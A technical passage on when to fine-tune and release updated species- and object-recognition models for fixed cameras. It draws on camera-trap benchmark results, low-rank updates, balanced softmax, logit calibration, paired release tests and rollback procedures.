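If no teacher model is accurate enough, people can label images from the site, and an engineer can fine-tune the model on them. Human labels avoid the teacher's mistakes, but they are usually few, and the updated model can be worse than the one it would replace. The operator therefore has to decide whether to train an update and whether to release it.

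### The StreamTrap experiments

The best public evidence for fixed cameras comes from StreamTrap, a camera-trap benchmark that Jeon and colleagues published in March 2026. They divided the images from each of 546 cameras into 30-day periods and merged any period with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one. They tested each model on the next period, after allowing it to train on the labels from all earlier periods. The score is balanced accuracy across species, averaged over the periods. A detector had already found and cropped the animals, so the tests measure only species identification.

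The starting point was BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for recognising species. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained it on 214 million images of 952,000 species and other biological groups. About 618,000 of the images came from camera traps. Like CLIP, it can name what an image shows without training on data from the site, by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of possible names.

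Used this way, BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. It averaged 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. Gu and colleagues had measured an average of only 53.9% for BioCLIP 2 on five camera-trap datasets. One likely reason is that StreamTrap gives the model a short list of the species found at each camera. On ten cameras, replacing this list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 37.8%.

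Jeon and colleagues compared the model's average confidence at each camera, which can be measured without labels, with its accuracy there. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras did not fit the pattern. Labelling a small sample is therefore a safer way for an operator to judge whether a new camera will be one of the easy ones.

The table shows the results of fine-tuning BioCLIP 2 for each camera. The 20 cameras were chosen to cover a wide range of accuracy without adaptation. The last column averages the published results for all 116 cameras on which every experiment was completed, including these 20.

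| Model | 20 cameras | 116 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 75.8 | 79 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all past labels | 53.2 | 63 |
| Improved recipe on all past labels | 82.2 | 83 |
| Improved recipe on labels from every period | 90.4 | 89 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, from 66.0% to 11.4% at one of them. The improved recipe, described below, gained 6.4 points on the 20 cameras but only about 4 on the larger group. The model in the last row trained on images from the periods used to test it, though not on the test images. It is a reference model that no operator could have in time.

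### Why ordinary fine-tuning failed

Camera traps photograph whatever walks past, so a few species account for most of the images. At the average StreamTrap camera, the two most common species make up about 71% of the images (roughly 4,500), while the two rarest together have about 49.

Ordinary training minimises the average error across all images, and a network can reduce that most quickly by favouring the common species. A large network can also memorise the few pictures of a rare species, including their backgrounds, without learning to recognise the animal elsewhere. Both problems cause errors on rare species, which lowers balanced accuracy.

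After ordinary fine-tuning, several cameras' scores are exactly 50.0%, 33.3% or 25.0%. A model that gave every image the same label would get these scores in tests with two, three or four species. The researchers do not report accuracy by species, but the figures suggest that at some cameras the model had almost stopped distinguishing between species.

The species mix also changes. If wildebeest first arrive in the fourth month, a model trained on the first three has never had a picture of one from that camera, and each training step has lowered its score for "wildebeest". Jeon and colleagues measure such changes with the Temporal Class Distribution Shift. If p_c(j) is the share of species c in period j, it is:

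shift = average over consecutive periods of Σ |p_c(j) − p_c(j + 1)|

The sum runs over all species. Suppose a camera records 80% zebras and 20% jackals in one month, then 50% zebras, 30% jackals and 20% wildebeest in the next. The shift is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (no species in common). The researchers show two example cameras, with averages of 0.12 and 0.77.

The measure doesn't capture changes in the background, and small samples inflate it. Two hundred images in bursts of ten amount to about 20 independent sightings. Even if the true mix stayed at half zebras and half jackals, 20 sightings a month would produce an average shift of about 0.25 by chance.

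Changes over time are only part of the explanation. Training on every period largely removes the shift between training and test images, but when the researchers did this with the ordinary method, the resulting model was still worse than the unadapted one at 214 of the 546 cameras. Imbalance and scarce examples were enough to make the model worse at those cameras.

### Low-rank updates

The improved recipe has two parts. The first limits how much of the network can change. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

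W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns, where r is a small number called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as r × (n_in + n_out). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

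An update of this kind can change the network's behaviour in only a few directions, so the network is less able to memorise 49 pictures or overwrite what it learned from 214 million. After training, the engineer can add BA to W₀, so the updated model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a server can store the large model once, with a separate small update for each camera.

Jeon and colleagues used a rank of 8 in the network's attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches of an image.

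### Balanced softmax

The second part of the recipe changes the training loss. A classifier gives each class c a score s_c, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Balanced softmax multiplies each term by n_c, the number of training images in that class. For an image whose correct class is y, the loss is:

loss = −log [n_y × exp(s_y) / Σ n_c × exp(s_c)]

Suppose the training set has 900 zebras and 100 jackals, and a dark, blurred crop could equally well be either. Nine out of ten such crops in the training set will show zebras, so an ordinary network learns to give "zebra" a logit about 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9). With balanced softmax, the class counts already supply the factor of 9 during training, so the network can leave the two logits equal. During use, the program drops the counts, and the model's predictions then assume that zebras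 and jackals are equally common.

*Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) introduced balanced softmax for models that are trained on unbalanced data but scored with every class counted equally. An operator may instead need correct totals for each species. If 90% of the animals at the site are still zebras, a model trained with this method will label too many blurred zebras as jackals. Adding the logarithm of each species' expected share to its logit corrects this, provided that the expected shares are about right.

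Low-rank updates and balanced softmax worked much better together than separately. In a test on 20 cameras with training images from every period, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%, low-rank updates alone 86.0%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, and the combination 90.3%. Jeon and colleagues write that each part alone brought a marginal improvement, but balanced softmax alone lowered the score. They did not repeat the comparison with only past labels, so how much each part contributes in real use is unknown.

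### Where the recipe helped

The gains depended heavily on how well the unadapted model did. At the eight of the 20 cameras where it scored below 71%, the recipe trained on past labels added 16 points on average. At the six where it scored above 84%, the recipe lowered the score by 2 points. The recipe did worse than the unadapted model at five of the 20 cameras, although Jeon and colleagues describe it as consistently better. An operator whose model already does well at a camera can expect little gain from fine-tuning there and risks making the model worse.

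With labels from every period, the recipe beat the unadapted model at 474 of the 546 cameras, compared with 332 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the other 72 cameras lost 5 points or less. The researchers attribute losses of 5 to 10 points mainly to blurred or badly exposed training images. Six cameras lost more than 10 points, and their training and test images differed sharply. For example, the training set might contain mostly daytime pictures and the test set mostly night ones. This can happen even with a random split, because the researchers kept each burst of pictures together in either the training or the test set.

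The main results exclude any species with fewer than ten images in a period, though ecologists often care most about these species. When the researchers added them to the test at ten cameras, the unadapted model scored 73.1% and the recipe with past labels scored 73.4%. The recipe with labels from every period had been the best of the three without the rare species, but it scored only 66.8% with them, apparently because more training on common animals had made the model worse at recognising rare ones.

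Fine-tuning helped most when the model had no list of local species. Across all 1,096 classes, the unadapted model scored 37.8% and the model trained with the recipe on past labels scored 76.7%, presumably because it had learned from the local labels which species occur there.

### Correcting the logits of missing classes

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks on half the classes in two collections of sketches, paintings and similar pictures. Accuracy on those classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, but accuracy on the other half, which the networks had learned in pretraining, fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

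The network had not forgotten the absent classes. When it had to choose only among them, it did as well as before or better. The trouble was that fine-tuning had raised the logits of the trained classes above those of the absent ones, so almost every image ended up in a trained class. The remedy is to add a constant γ to the logit of every absent class:

prediction = class with the highest (s_c + γ if c is absent, otherwise s_c)

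Suppose the model gives an image of a wildebeest a logit of 8 for "wildebeest", a class absent from training, and 9 for "zebra". Adding γ = 2 to the "wildebeest" logit raises it to 10, so the model correctly predicts "wildebeest". But it would also misclassify a zebra with the same two original logits as a wildebeest. Choosing γ therefore means trading errors on classes absent from training for errors on classes included in it.

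Mai and colleagues propose two ways to choose γ without images of the absent classes. The first uses the average gap, on the fine-tuning images, between the logits of absent classes and those of trained classes other than the correct one. The second leaves out some of the trained classes, fine-tunes on the rest and selects the γ that balances the accuracy of the two groups. The table gives accuracy in percent over all classes. The last row used test labels to choose γ, so it shows only what a perfect choice could achieve.

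| Model | Sketches and renditions | Eight varied datasets | Office-Home objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 58.3 | 63.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 43.3 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| With γ from the average gap | 55.9 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| With γ from pretended absences | 57.1 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| With γ from test labels | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.7 |

The value from the average gap helped in all three cases. The value from pretended absences did better in two cases but lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in the third. None of these pictures came from fixed cameras, so an operator should treat either value as a starting point and check it on labelled images from the site.

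### Mixing old and new weights

Weight interpolation averages the weights of the original model, θ, and the fine-tuned one, θ′:

mixed weights = α × θ + (1 − α) × θ′

Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the fine-tuned one. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the method as WiSE-FT, uses the opposite convention, so it is worth checking which model α refers to before copying a setting. With a low-rank update, mixing is the same as multiplying the update by 1 − α, since the mixed matrix is W₀ + (1 − α)BA.

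An equal mix (α = 0.5) is a reasonable default. On ordinary photographs and five shifted versions of them, the best fixed α beat 0.5 by at most 0.4 points on average. You can try other values without retraining, but you need labels to compare them.

Jeon and colleagues tested calibration and interpolation on 50 further cameras. They also tried reusing whichever earlier model suited the next period best, which could help when a season returns. The recipe alone scored 79.8%. Calibration raised this to 83.7%, interpolation to 83.2% and choosing among earlier models to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of the reference model trained on every period.

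These gains are upper limits. The researchers chose γ, α and the earlier model using labels from the same images they used for scoring, which an operator would not have. They also selected cameras where the reference model beat the unadapted one. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the settings were chosen from past images alone.

### Whether to keep updating

Jeon and colleagues tested whether a model can stop learning after a while. Using eight cameras with more than a year of images, they froze the model at different points and scored it on all later periods. The model scored 76.2% without adaptation, 73.1% when frozen after a quarter of the periods, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. The 84.9% reported for a model that used every period must come from a different kind of test, because no later periods remain to score it on.

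The researchers conclude that continued updating brings cumulative gains. They may be right, but each model was tested on a different set of periods, and the later periods may have been easier. Scoring all the frozen models on the same last quarter would settle the question. Early updates do seem to warrant caution, since the model frozen after a quarter of the periods did worse than the model with no adaptation.

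Each update also takes labels and computing time, so it helps to know in advance whether one is worthwhile. The researchers call this the adapt-or-skip problem. At the end of a period, the operator has the current model, the labels from earlier periods and the new, unlabeled images. Updating is the right choice if the updated model would be more accurate than the current one in the next period, but the operator has no data from that period yet.

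One evaluation used cases from 80 cameras, chosen so that updating helped in half of them and hurt in the other half. Where it helped, the updated model scored 89.6% and the old one 64.6%. Where it hurt, the updated model scored 65.3% and the old one 86.2%. Wrongly releasing or withholding an update therefore lowered the score by more than 20 points on average.

Two simple rules for deciding whether to update the model did no better than chance. One was to update when the model's average confidence fell below a threshold, and the other was to update when the new images' embeddings lay far from the averages of the known species. Each made the right choice in 47% to 48% of cases. Following them gave accuracies of 75.9% and 76.4%, compared with 77.4% for choosing at random and 87.8% for always choosing correctly. The cases were selected so that updating helped in half of them, so the experiment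 does not show how often updates help in practice.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats the decision as one about costs. It recommends retraining when:

probability of a shift > cost of an update / cost of keeping an outdated model

If labelling, training and testing an update cost $300 and a season of poor counts would cost $1,500, the operator should update once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. This rule assumes that an update fixes the problem whenever there is a shift, but in StreamTrap updates often did not. The operator should therefore use the probability that the update will help instead of the probability of a shift, and should include the harm from a bad update in the cost of updating.

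Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that these costs are hard to specify and that only a few examples are usually available when the decision is due. Their method forecasts the model's future performance and accounts for the uncertainty of the forecast. It is simpler for a camera operator to train the update and measure whether it is better before anyone relies on it.

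### A fresh labelled sample

The release test needs a sample recorded after the newest training image and drawn the same way as an audit sample. The engineer should use a separate sample to choose γ, α, the length of training and the best of several candidate updates.

The operator should also write down the conditions for release before seeing the results, because anyone who sets them afterwards will be tempted to excuse a class that failed. The conditions might be a gain in balanced accuracy, no drop of more than 5 points on any camera, and no drop on any class that triggers an alert.

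### A paired test

Running both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because hard images are hard for both. Suppose the operator labels 400 independent images. The new model corrects 40 of the old model's errors and makes 24 errors that the old one did not. On the other 336 images, both are right or both are wrong. The net gain is:

(40 − 24) / 400 = 4 percentage points

If the models were equally good, each of the 64 differing results would be as likely to favour one as the other. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √64 = 8, so:

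z = (40 − 24) / √(40 + 24) = 16 / 8 = 2.0

This is just above the usual limit of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the new model is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. An exact calculation, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. The operator should treat this result as encouraging but borderline.

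Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would waste information. If the old model is right on 80% of the images and the new one on 84%, that calculation gives a z of only 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the paired comparison. Ignoring correlation between frames would overstate z. With a design effect of 2, the paired z falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

A sample of 400 images is also rather small. If the true gain is 4 points and the models differ in correctness on 16% of images, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the gain. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 images.

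To compare the two models, a person needs to label only the images on which they disagree, because the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the program runs both models on 780 random images, perhaps 150 will need labels. This shows which model is better but not how accurate either one is, so it does not replace the regular audit.

### Checks by camera and by class

A model can improve overall while getting much worse on one class. Suppose 30 of the 400 images show bicycles, and the new model corrects one error on them but adds nine. Its accuracy on bicycles falls by eight images out of 30, or 27 points, and z is (1 − 9) / √10 = −2.5. In a system with six classes, this loss alone lowers balanced accuracy by 4.4 points. A city that uses the cameras to plan cycle lanes should reject the update, even if it improves accuracy on cars.

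Testing every combination of camera and class would raise many false alarms, and most combinations would have too few images to reveal a real loss. It is more practical to test each class over all cameras and each camera over all classes, then label more images wherever a result looks doubtful. A class with only five images in the sample may have lost accuracy even if the test shows no loss, so that result does not count as a pass.

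If the update helps only some cameras, which is likely given StreamTrap's results, the operator can release it for those cameras and keep the old model on the rest. With low-rank updates, keeping both versions takes little extra storage.

### Trial run and rollback

Before the switch, the new model can run beside the old one on live video for a week or two, while users see only the old model's outputs. This reveals problems that test images cannot, such as a server that falls behind at rush hour, a different image size in the live software, or bounding boxes that flicker from frame to frame. The operator can compare detections per hour and label a random sample of frames where the models disagree, including some from night and bad weather. If the server cannot run both models at full speed, the operator can run the new one on every tenth frame and test its speed separately before release.

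The next step is to switch a few cameras to the updated model, preferably cameras with different views and traffic, and wait for the next audit before switching the rest. Cameras that trigger safety alerts should come late in the order.

To be able to return the cameras to the old model within minutes (a rollback), the operator stores everything that determines the output as one version: the weights, the class list, the confidence thresholds, any γ and the code that resizes the images. Restoring the old weights with the new thresholds would create an untested system. The operator should also write down the conditions for a rollback, for example a fall of more than 5 points in an audit or a sudden halving of the pedestrian count that the weather does not explain, and practise the procedure once before it is needed.

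A rollback undoes a bad update, but it also brings back the problem the update was meant to fix. If a year has passed and the street has changed, the old model may be worse than the faulty new one. Running the old model on each month's audit images shows whether it is still a usable fallback.
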